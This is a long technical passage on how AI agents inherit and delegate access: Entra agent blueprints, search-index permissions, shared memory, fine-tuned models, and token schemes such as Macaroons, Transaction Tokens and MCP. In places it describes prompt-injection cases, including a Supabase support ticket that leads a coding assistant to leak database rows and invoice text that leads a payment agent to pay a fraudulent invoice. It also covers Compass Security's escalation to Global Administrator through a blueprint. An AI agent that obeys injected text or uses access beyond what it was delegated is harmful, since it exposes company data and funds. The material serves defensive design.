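It would be safer if a developer could make one permission inheritable without including the API's other permissions. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether this is possible. *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* lists only two settings for each API, "all allowed" and "none", although developers can set them separately for delegated and app-only permissions. With "all allowed", agents also inherit any permission for that API that an administrator later grants to the blueprint principal. The technical reference for Graph still describes a third setting, in which the developer lists individual delegated scopes, and recommends it for "fine-grained control".

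The third setting worked when outside researchers tried it. The security company Semperis explains how to list individual delegated scopes, and found that app-only permissions can be listed the same way, although Microsoft hasn't documented this. Compass Security also describes making a single permission inheritable. A company can probably use such a list today, but it would be unwise to depend on it because Microsoft's main guidance no longer mentions it.

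Without a list, agents inherit every permission on an inheritable API that the administrator grants to the blueprint principal. Suppose the northern office wants its assistant to create calendar entries. If the administrator grants that permission to the blueprint principal and the calendar API is inheritable, the other three assistants can create entries too. To avoid this, the administrator has to grant the permission directly to the northern assistant.

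### The case for templates

Microsoft's main argument for inheritable permissions is that an administrator can review a request once instead of approving the same permissions for every copy of an agent. Forty copies that each need five permissions would otherwise require two hundred grants. A single review may well be safer if the administrator would become careless when repeating it for each copy. The copies are also more likely to be set up the same way.

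Templates also make it easier to withdraw access. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint prevents all its agents from signing in, and that a Conditional Access policy on the blueprint applies to every agent made from it. If the company discovered a fault in the invoice assistant, it could stop all the offices' copies in one step, without finding them first.

These advantages depend on the agents doing the same job. If the four offices need different permissions and the administrator grants them all to the blueprint principal, each assistant gets the permissions meant for all four. Microsoft advises against inheritance for some agents, such as one that a small team of administrators uses for sensitive tasks. In that example, the developer leaves the powerful permissions out of the inheritable list so that somebody has to approve each installation. Blueprints for narrower jobs would also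 help, but would require more reviews.

### What Compass Security tested

In June 2026 Compass Security published tests of which permissions an agent identity can hold and who can control one. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions on 79 resources, and Entra blocked 97 and allowed the other 944. Compass rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous, all of them app-only and for Microsoft Graph. For example, Entra blocked a permission to create and change any application's registration, but allowed a similar one that lets an agent add credentials to existing applications, which it could then use to act as those applications.

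Entra also blocked agents from receiving the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory, but it allowed some other privileged roles. The blocks help prevent the worst mistakes, but a company can't assume that every permission they allow is safe. The figures don't show how much access real agents have, because an administrator still has to approve each grant.

Compass also ran about 460 tests of who could change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities, using different roles, forms of ownership and API permissions. Only 60 attempts succeeded. Two general roles for administering applications gave no control over agents, and an agent's sponsor could only add other sponsors. But a blueprint's owner, or anyone with the AI Administrator or Agent ID Administrator role, could make every change Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding new credentials.

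This matters because an agent identity has permissions but no credentials of its own. When one of the regional assistants needs a token, it gets one in three steps:

1. The assistant's program signs in to Entra with the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra issues an exchange token for that agent identity.
3. The program trades the exchange token for an access token, which contains that agent's direct and inherited permissions.

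None of these steps needs a secret that only the northern assistant has, so someone who can add a credential to the blueprint can complete them for any of the four assistants, including one with a direct grant that the others lack. Anyone who controls a blueprint, such as its owner, therefore effectively has the combined access of all its agents. In one of Compass Security's demonstrations, an ordinary account owned a blueprint whose agent could assign administrative roles, and Compass used that agent to make the account a Global Administrator.

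A company that reviews only its agents would overlook the owner, whose account may have no unusual permissions. Compass recommends treating ownership of such a blueprint, and the two administrator roles, as highly privileged. Compass tested for about two weeks, in a product that Microsoft changes often, and didn't consider Conditional Access policies, which might stop some of these sign-ins.

A supplier can publish a blueprint for customers to add to their own directories while keeping the blueprint's credentials, so control can also lie outside the company. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal can always create new agent identities, even when the admin centre shows no such permission. If the company approved a supplier's invoice blueprint, the supplier, or anyone who stole the blueprint's credential, could create more agents in the company's directory. These agents would inherit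 any app-only permissions that the administrator had approved and the supplier had made inheritable, without another request for consent. The company can end the arrangement by deleting the blueprint principal from its directory.

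## Access inherited through search indexes, memory and trained models

If the company deletes the finance manager's credentials from the invoice assistant, clerks may still be able to read the manager's files through it. The assistant doesn't need a credential for the document store if another program has already copied the documents elsewhere. The store's permissions don't protect copies in a search index, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, a saved answer or the weights of a trained model.

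### How a search index applies permissions

Companies often connect a model to their documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The program usually searches an index that another program has prepared in advance. Microsoft's Azure AI Search can index files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, along with their permissions:

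1. A crawler reads each file in SharePoint and the list of users and groups who may open it.
2. It splits the file into short passages and stores them in the index, attaching the list to every passage. It often adds an embedding, a series of numbers representing the passage's meaning.
3. When a clerk asks a question, the assistant's program sends the search service a query and a token that identifies the clerk.
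4. The service looks up the clerk's groups and builds a filter from them and the clerk's own ID.
5. It returns the best-matching passages whose lists include the clerk or one of those groups.
6. The program adds the passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

SharePoint never receives a request to open the file for the clerk, so the search service now has to enforce access. SharePoint's log shows that the crawler read the file but has no entry for the clerk.

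The crawler needs far more access than any clerk. Microsoft requires it to use app-only access, with either full control of every SharePoint site or a permission limited to sites that an administrator selects. The limited permission is much safer, since a crawler doesn't need to change files.

A mistake in step 3 used to expose everything the crawler had read. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* explains that two early versions returned all documents to a program that had a service key but sent no user token. Since November 2025, such a program has received only public documents. Staff with Microsoft's "elevated read" permission, which is meant for investigating wrong results, can still read the whole index. A developer with this permission could read payroll files in the index that they can't open in SharePoint.

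### Filtering before or after the search

A program can apply the asker's permissions at different points, or not at all:

| Approach | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The search returns the best matches to anyone | Every user gets the crawler's access |
| Filter before or during the search | The search considers only passages the user may read | The permissions in the index may be out of date |
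| Filter after the search | The program finds the best matches, then removes forbidden ones | A fault in the filter lets forbidden text reach the model |
| Separate indexes | The program searches only the indexes open to the user | Documents shared by several groups need several copies |

Filtering after the search is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA, a permission-checking system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "insufficient alone", because the index has already returned the forbidden passages and only the filter keeps them from the model. It recommends filtering during the search and again afterwards, with a separate index for the most restricted documents.

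A working filter applied after the search can be just as strict, however, and can respond faster when someone withdraws a document. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested this with poisoned documents, which an attacker has planted to mislead a model. A filter applied after the search let through none of the withdrawn documents. On one database, a filter inside the index still let them through in about 29–48% of tests run immediately after the withdrawal. Permission changes could be delayed in the same way.

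Late filtering can also leave a user with too few results. If the program retrieves the twenty best matches and a clerk is not allowed to read any of them, the clerk gets nothing, even if the twenty-first was one the clerk could read and would have answered the question.

*ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model as the filter, using it to judge whether a question or answer suits the user's role. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that this filter reached 85% accuracy over 389 queries, but that a simple fixed filter had a better F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms. When the documents already have reliable permissions, there is little reason to use a model to infer them.

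### Permissions that change after indexing

Suppose all thirty clerks could read a folder of supplier contracts when the crawler indexed it, and the finance manager later restricted the folder to managers. SharePoint will now refuse a clerk who tries to open a contract, but the assistant can still quote from it to that clerk because the index still has the old list of readers. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies here, though an index may keep that result for months.

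Azure AI Search picks up some of these changes. Since a preview version released in May 2026, each successful crawl has updated the recorded permissions of files that have their own permissions. Earlier previews recorded permissions only when they first indexed a file. But if someone changes the permissions of a folder, library or site, the crawler doesn't automatically update the files that inherit them. Restricting a whole folder is the obvious way to close off a set of contracts, but files that inherit the folder's permissions keep their old ones in the index until an administrator requests a full refresh. Microsoft warns that until then the index "serves stale ACL data" (an ACL, or access control list, is the list of who may open a file).

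When a clerk moves to another department, nobody has to index the files again, because the search service looks up group membership when the clerk searches.

A company can avoid the copied permissions by having the assistant query SharePoint directly. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, some of which the index doesn't support.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

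A filter can fail even when the permissions are up to date. Microsoft lets companies attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to emails and files, and set a policy that stops its Copilot assistant from processing anything with that label. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite such a policy.

According to the service notice quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February. TechInformed reports that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February. The public notices don't include the number of customers or emails involved.

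Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. But the policy was there to limit Copilot's access. A company may trust an employee with a confidential email and still not want an AI system to process it. A review that compared Copilot's access only with each user's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

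### Row-level security in databases

Row-level security is a database feature that determines which records each user may read. If the finance database limited clerks to payments for their own suppliers, two clerks could run the same query and get different rows. The database applies the rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on the assistant's program filtering the results.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) compared row-level security with filtering in the application's own code, using a test database divided among 20 customers. With the application's filter, 0.2% of 1,000 queries returned another customer's data, while none did with row-level security. The researchers simulated the bugs that caused the leaks, so the 0.2% doesn't show how often real filters fail.

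Row-level security can protect one clerk's records from another only if the database can identify the clerk behind each query, and the invoice assistant's service account hides the clerk's identity. Some databases also have service roles that are exempt from row-level security, and an assistant using one can read every row.

This happened in a 2025 demonstration involving Supabase, which provides databases and an open-source MCP server for them. Researchers at General Analysis described a developer who uses a coding assistant to read customers' support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes their finding that the assistant used the `service_role`, "which bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". A customer with no access to other people's records could write a ticket that made the assistant copy private data to where the customer could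 read it.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database enforced its rules on ordinary users but exempted the assistant's role. A reviewer who checks only that row-level security is switched on would miss the problem.

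Supabase said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It advised developers not to connect agents to live data, and planned a version of the server that would use a database's existing permissions and row-level rules. Supabase's read-only mode prevents an agent from changing records but doesn't restore the per-user limit on which records it can read.

Information can leak before the assistant returns any records. If a clerk types only part of a supplier's name, the assistant may ask which of three suppliers the clerk means, and one of them may be a firm the clerk's employer has secretly hired to plan redundancies. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions before showing such a list, as well as before running the query. At both points, a program outside the model should check permissions for the particular supplier, the type of data and the individual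 fields.

### Shared memory and saved answers

Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations and search them for context in later ones. Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice assistant that the company will soon drop a supplier. The next day, a clerk asks the assistant why that supplier's payment is late. If all users share one memory, the search may find the plan to drop the supplier and add it to the model's input. No file permission covers the plan, because the manager never wrote it in a file.

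Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this, but the assistant would also forget things that people had said in front of one another. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes labelling each item with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the item later only if everyone then present belongs to that audience:

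**people present now ⊆ item's audience**

If the assistant can't identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public items. A summary made from several items gets only the audience they have in common:

**summary's audience = audience of first source ∩ audience of second source ∩ …**

If a summary draws on one source from a meeting with Alice and Bob and another from a meeting with Bob and Carol, the assistant may use it with Bob but not with Alice or Carol. The assistant's owner belongs to every audience. An authorized person can also approve a wider audience for a particular item.

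Liu tested the method on 10,000 invented conversation histories. Without an audience check, 82% of the contexts prepared for the model contained at least one forbidden item. With the check, none of 200,000 did, and neither did those from a simpler method that filtered after the search. The check also raised the share of relevant facts people were entitled to that appeared in the top five items from 67% to 97%, because facts about other people no longer took up those places.

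Liu designed the histories to include many similar facts about different people, so the 82% isn't an estimate for real assistants. It also counts what entered the model's input, not what the model revealed. Without the check, the model gave a fact about the wrong person in only 7 of 9,984 answers, too few to confirm that the check reduces such errors. The method also depends on identifying people correctly. If the assistant mistakes a clerk for the finance manager, it will reveal the manager's plan to the clerk even though it applies the rule correctly.

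Memory can also keep information after it has been withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that checking where a record came from doesn't catch this, because a cancelled company policy did come from the company. The memory system has to check whether the record is still valid each time an agent reads it.

A cache of finished answers can cause the same leak. To save time, a program may store the answer to a common question and reuse it when someone else asks the same thing. If the finance manager asks which contracts end this year and a clerk later asks the same question, the clerk could receive the manager's answer, including contracts the clerk may not read. The filter in the index wouldn't prevent this because the program doesn't query the index to answer the clerk. To prevent the leak, the program can share saved answers only among users with identical permissions,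 and delete them when those permissions or the documents change.

### Models trained on restricted documents

Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on ten years of supplier contracts. This further training on the contracts adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A search index can store a list of permitted readers beside each passage, but the weights don't hold each contract separately, so there is nowhere to attach such a list. Any clerk who uses the model may be able to extract information it learned from a restricted contract. The weights stay the same if the company later deletes the contract or changes who may read it.

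One solution is to train separate parts of the model for different groups. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a design called Permissioned LLMs, with a separate adapter for each "access domain", a set of documents with the same permissions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a program can load when needed. The company could train one adapter on payroll documents and load it only for payroll staff. A program outside the model would then decide who gets access, and an adapter that wasn't loaded couldn't reveal anything. The design suits a company whose documents divide neatly between departments, but it would need a great many adapters if many contracts each had their own list of readers.

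Other researchers keep all the knowledge in one model and try to control its output. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this without further training. It alters the model's activations, the values the model computes while producing an answer, according to the user's permission class. According to the paper, isolating restricted knowledge in particular weights is impractical because that knowledge is mixed with the model's general abilities. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in the model's internal representations as it generates text. These methods may make a leak less likely, but the restricted knowledge is still in the model, so a user may receive it if the intervention fails.

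*Privacy Conductor* takes the stricter view that a language model can't be trusted to decide who should receive a document. It places the access check between the assistant and the document store, and the check ignores how the user words the request. The company could fine-tune the invoice assistant's model only on material that every clerk may read, and keep restricted contracts in an index that filters them for each user.

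### When permitted documents reveal a secret

An assistant can reveal something confidential even when all these checks work correctly. Suppose a clerk is allowed to read three records: a payment to a law firm that handles redundancies, a notice ending the lease on the northern office, and an email cancelling that office's equipment order. None of them contains the plan to close the office, but if the clerk asks an assistant about the office's recent spending, it might infer the plan from the three records and include it in the answer.

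The clerk could have worked this out alone, but would rarely have had time to compare so many records. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether a user is authorized to see the result. Their proposed NIST project may not settle this for document assistants, because it excludes retrieval-augmented generation. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

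Microsoft has a partial answer for files that Copilot creates. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that since July 2026 these files have inherited the highest sensitivity label found in the data Copilot used. A report based on one highly confidential document and several ordinary ones will therefore be labelled highly confidential. But if all three records about the northern office were labelled "Internal", a report announcing its closure would be "Internal" too. Liu's rule for summaries has the same gap, since a clerk who is allowed to see every source is also allowed to see what the sources reveal together.

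Combining data can also make it less sensitive. The company's total spending on suppliers may be harmless even if some of the invoices are secret, but both rules would restrict the total as tightly as the most secret invoice. Someone who understands the information would have to approve an exception, which is practical for a monthly report but not for every answer an assistant gives.

The company can at least limit which sources the assistant combines. Clerks rarely need property leases to find out why a payment is late, so the company could leave the leases out of the assistant's index, even though every clerk is allowed to read them in the document store.

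## Passing authority from one agent or service to the next

An assistant that has inherited access can hand part of its work to another agent, which then needs access too. Suppose the company adds a new invoice system and lets the invoice assistant both read and pay invoices there, using a delegated token limited to what the signed-in clerk may do. It also adds a second agent, the invoice reader, which extracts amounts and due dates from suppliers' invoices. When a clerk asks how much the company owes a printing firm, the assistant asks the reader to go through the firm's invoices. The reader can get access to them in three ways:

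- The assistant forwards its own token. The reader can then do everything the token allows, including paying invoices, and the invoice system attributes its requests to the assistant.
- The authorization server issues a new token for the reader. This token can allow less than the assistant's and can name both agents.
- The reader uses its own identity, with permissions that an administrator gave it. The invoice system applies those permissions and may not know which clerk or agent asked for the work.

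### Attenuation

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time an agent passes it on, so that no recipient has more than the giver:

**recipient's authority ⊆ giver's authority**

If each agent in a chain can do no more than the one that handed it the task, the last agent can do no more than the first. An agent with its own identity can break this rule. For example, if an administrator has let an invoice-reading agent see invoices from all four regional offices, a clerk who may see only the northern office's invoices could use it to get figures from the others.

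Forwarding the token meets the condition but still gives the reader too much. The reader's job is only to read invoices, yet it receives a credential that can also pay them. Its authority is the same as the assistant's, and every set is a subset of itself. Least privilege therefore calls for another condition:

**recipient's authority ⊆ authority the task requires**

The developer can write a fixed rule into the program around the assistant's model, so that the invoice reader always gets a read-only token. The model shouldn't determine what access the task requires, because text in an invoice could influence its output.

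If the invoice system has a single scope that covers both reading and paying, the authorization server can't issue a token that only allows reading. The company could instead put a small program between the reader and the invoice system to keep the credential and accept only requests to read. Or the assistant's program could fetch the invoices itself and send their text to the reader, so the reader wouldn't need a credential.

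Even with several scopes, a server can't always determine which is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that attenuation depends on an ordering of scopes, and that this ordering differs from one field to another. `invoices.read` is obviously narrower than `invoices.manage`, but `invoices.reconcile` might include making a payment. Somebody who knows the invoice system has to define the order.

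### Nested actor claims

Token exchange can record each handover in nested `act` claims. Suppose the assistant gives the reader a token meant for the reader, which the reader exchanges for one that works in the invoice system. The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "invoice-system",
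  "scope": "invoices.read"
}
```

The clerk is still the subject. The outer `act` claim names the reader, the current actor, and the inner one names the assistant, which acted earlier. In a longer chain, the first agent would be the most deeply nested.

Jones and colleagues require a system that receives a token to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". The invoice system can therefore refuse the reader, but it can't use the inner claim to accept the reader only when the assistant has called the reader. The authorization server could apply that rule during the exchange, because the assistant is still the current actor in the token that the reader presents. It couldn't apply such a rule to an agent two handovers back.

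A record of the chain doesn't narrow anyone's access. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a token with a narrower scope but don't require it to. A program can also accidentally request more access than it needs, because a request that lists several scopes and several systems covers every scope at every system. If a program needs to read invoices and write to the document store, and puts both in one request, it also requests write access to the invoice system.

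Token exchange also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules, some of which show the recipient the whole chain and others only part of it.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

An agent with a capability token can narrow its authority without asking a server. Two token formats, Macaroons (introduced in 2014) and the newer Biscuit, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) call such tokens "a natural fit for delegation chains".

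Suppose the invoice system issues the assistant a Macaroon, and three handovers follow:

| Handover | Restriction added | What the token now allows |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice system to assistant | None | Reading and paying any supplier's invoices |
| Assistant to invoice reader | Action is "read" | Reading any supplier's invoices |
| Invoice reader to translation agent | Supplier is the printing firm | Reading the printing firm's invoices |
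| Translation agent to text-recognition service | Time is before 14:30 | Reading the printing firm's invoices until 14:30 |

The invoice system accepts a request only if it satisfies every restriction in the token. So the text-recognition service couldn't gain the right to pay by adding the restriction "action is 'pay'". Adding it would make the token useless, since no single action is both reading and paying.

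A chain of signatures protects the restrictions. HMAC is a function that calculates a short code from a key and a piece of text, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the key. The invoice system calculates the first signature with its own secret key, and each holder uses the current signature as the key for the next:

**s₀ = HMAC(secret key, token identifier)**

**s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action is read")**

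**s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier is the printing firm")**

**s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before 14:30")**

Each holder passes on the restrictions but only the latest signature. The text-recognition service has s₃ but can't recover s₂, so it can't remove the time limit and still produce a valid token. The invoice system has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. Biscuit instead uses public-key signatures, which let a system check a token without holding the key used to issue it.

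An agent can narrow one of these tokens before passing it on, but doesn't have to. If the assistant's developer forgets to add the first restriction, the reader can pay invoices. The assistant also keeps its original token, so restricting the reader's copy doesn't limit a compromised assistant. Unless the issuer also ties the token to a particular program, anyone who steals it can use it within its limits.

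### Transaction Tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that carries information about who made a request and what it was for to every service that handles it. The token works only within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls and policies.

When a request arrives from outside, the first service exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token. The new token contains the user's identity, the purpose and a unique transaction number, and can also include details of the request. In the draft's example, these are an instruction to buy, a company's ticker symbol and a quantity of 100 shares. For the invoice assistant, they could be an invoice number, a supplier and an amount. Each service checks the token and passes it on unchanged, so a service in the middle can't alter the amount without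 invalidating the signature.

The last service gets the same transaction token as the first, so authority isn't narrowed at every handover. The protection comes from limiting the token to one transaction and a lifetime of minutes or less. The issuing service must not give a transaction token a wider scope than the original access token, and must refuse to issue one if it can't determine the original scope. It may replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but not a broader one.

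The fixed details suit a payment better than an open question. When a clerk asks why a supplier is complaining, nobody knows yet which invoices the agents will need, so the company would have to start with a broad purpose, such as reading that supplier's records, and start a separate transaction for any payment. A thief could also reuse a stolen token until it expired. Services can refuse repeated transaction numbers, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible when several copies of a service run at once.

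In August 2026, the proposal was well advanced at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, but wasn't yet a standard. The working group's last call for comments on version 8 closed on 10 April, and version 11 followed on 30 July. In August, the IETF's tracker showed that the group had reached consensus and was waiting for a write-up. The group aimed to submit the draft in December to the IETF's steering group for approval.

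The main draft has no dedicated field for an AI agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes two fields, one for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that started it. As of May, it was an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

### Access across organisations

Transaction tokens stop at the edge of the trust domain. Suppose the invoice assistant needs to check a delivery in a courier firm's system, where the clerks already sign in with their company accounts. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is meant for this situation (a JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common token format). Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe the following steps:

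1. The clerk signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, the service that handles sign-in for its applications.
2. The assistant's program sends proof of the sign-in to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the courier's authorization server.
3. The program presents the grant to that server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token. It can also allow less than the program asked for, or refuse.
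4. The program uses the access token to look up the delivery.

With ordinary OAuth, the clerk would approve a direct connection between the assistant and the courier that wouldn't be visible to the company's identity provider. Here the identity provider has to issue the grant, so the company can block the connection for all its clerks in one place. But the clerks no longer approve it individually, so the company has to decide in its policy which of them need this access.

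The grant works for only one authorization server, so the courier's system can't reuse it to call a warehouse firm's system. For that call, it needs a new grant from an identity provider that the warehouse firm trusts, or some other arrangement.

The draft lets a program send a token that names the agent, but it doesn't define how the identity provider should check that token or whether the resulting grant should include an `act` claim. The courier may therefore learn which clerk the request is for but not which agent is making it. Parecki and colleagues also warn that a program could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's and so overstate the agent's authority. Version 4 of the draft, from May 2026, was a working-group document due to expire on 22 November, and was at an earlier stage than Transaction Tokens.

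### What MCP requires

The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and applies its rules to servers that an AI application reaches over HTTP, the web's usual protocol. A server that communicates with the application directly on the same computer should instead take its credentials from its environment, much like the local agents that inherit a user's access.

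Where the rules apply, each token works for one MCP server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other recipient. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, notes that clients have had to name the server since June 2025 but that many developers still leave the name out. Several changes in the July revision concern the authorization server. For example, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must now check which server sent an authorization response if the response identifies it.

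An MCP server often has to call another system to do its work. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the client's token and requires it to use a separate token issued by the other system's authorization server. If the invoice reader ran as an MCP server, the assistant couldn't give it a token for the invoice system to pass along.

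But these rules don't require the separate token to be narrower than the client's, or even to represent the same user. The reader could follow them and still call the invoice system through a service account that can pay any invoice. MCP also has no rule for recording which agents a request has passed through.

Within a single connection, MCP encourages access to grow. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, a client acting for a user should ask for a new token with the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before:

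**scopes requested next = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now**

This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly. But if the assistant reads invoices, makes one payment, and then goes back to reading, its new token can still make payments. A careful developer would use a separate, short-lived token for the payment.

In practice, many servers lack even the basic protections. A 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that more than 40% of 7,973 public MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

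### Eight requirements and a test of a broker

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product for controlling agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. They derive eight requirements and rate nine existing standards and token formats against them:

| Requirement | What it means | Rated as providing it in full |
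|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Attenuation | Each handover can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens tied to their holder | A stolen token doesn't work elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
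| Key rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation | A withdrawal of authority quickly reaches every enforcement point | None |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain | None |
| Enforcement outside the model | The model never decides what it may do | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and OpenID Connect adds user sign-in to OAuth. The researchers rated nine specifications against eight requirements, based on their own reading of the texts. None of the nine meets all eight requirements, and no standard combines them for one agent delegating to another.

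The researchers then examined MCP and three toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July specification for MCP. By default, the three toolkits met none of the requirements and stopped none of four threats: an agent misled into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an agent gaining extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens but not against the other three threats.

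Agents built with these toolkits may still be protected, since developers can add their own checks, and none of the three is presented as an authorization system. The researchers' ratings for MCP are inconsistent. One table gives it partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit, while another does the reverse. A 2026 study by Mellafe Zuvic independently supports the finding about LangGraph, reporting that it doesn't recheck authorization for each call the model makes.

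To meet all eight requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it.

In the researchers' tests, the broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The researchers also simulated 2,000 delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

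The two figures largely reflect how the researchers set up the simulation. The shared credential gave the sub-agent access to everything in the environment, while the broker allowed exactly the actions in each sub-task, which averaged 1.5. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore put less weight on the size of the reduction than on the broker's limit staying the same as the environment grows. This is an advantage because connecting another system to a shared credential exposes that system to every agent that has the credential.

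The test is weaker evidence of how the broker would work in a real company, because it used no live model and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the toolkits they examined. They also designed both the broker and the attacks on it, and haven't released the code for others to test. In another test, an attacker who could present another agent's identity was able to use that agent's stolen token, so the broker depends on a reliable way of identifying programs.

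Somebody also has to define each sub-task. The simulation supplied these definitions, but in a real deployment the assistant might choose what to delegate. A compromised assistant could then give the reader permission to pay invoices, and the broker would allow it because the assistant has that permission itself.

### Checking relationships instead of tokens

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, keep the rules for delegation out of the token. Their framework stores relationships between users, agents and resources in a central graph, and checks the graph whenever an agent makes a request. An agent may use a resource only if all of the following are true:

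- A user has permission to use the resource.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that user to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

A delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. Suppose a clerk delegates to the invoice assistant for an hour, and the assistant delegates to the reader. When the clerk's delegation expires, both agents lose access. They also lose it at the next check if the clerk moves to payroll and loses permission to see the invoices. With ordinary tokens, both agents might keep their access until the tokens expired.

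Ibrahim and Li prove that these three conditions hold whenever their framework allows an agent's request, and that adding agents doesn't change what human users may do. But they don't prove that each agent has less authority than the one before it, because they leave the ordering of scopes to whoever designs the policy.

In the basic version of the framework, a delegation doesn't specify an action. If the clerk may both read and pay invoices, and the company has opened both permissions to agents, the invoice reader gets both because all three conditions hold, even though the assistant asked it only to read. To prevent this, the company would have to add a condition that limits the delegation to reading.

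The researchers tested the framework's speed on invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents. This is still fast enough for most assistants.

The framework works best within one organisation, because it assumes a central service that every agent can reach and whose decisions every system enforces. An agent can present a capability token to a system that has never contacted such a service. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is also central, but it can tie each token to a particular agent, whereas the graph relies on a separate service to identify the agent. A company could use tokens to identify agents and the graph to decide what they may do.

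### Misuse within the delegated scope

None of these methods checks whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. Suppose the assistant delegates to a payment agent that is allowed to pay the printing firm up to £5,000. A fraudulent invoice for £4,000 arrives in the firm's name, and text in it causes the agent to pay. The token is genuine, the supplier is correct and the amount is below the limit, so a broker would approve the payment.

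Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker stops an agent from being misled into misusing its authority, but it does so only when the misuse goes beyond the delegated task. Their stated goal is to prevent an agent from exceeding the authority it was given. In the simulation, a sub-agent could still perform its 1.5 permitted actions for the wrong reason.

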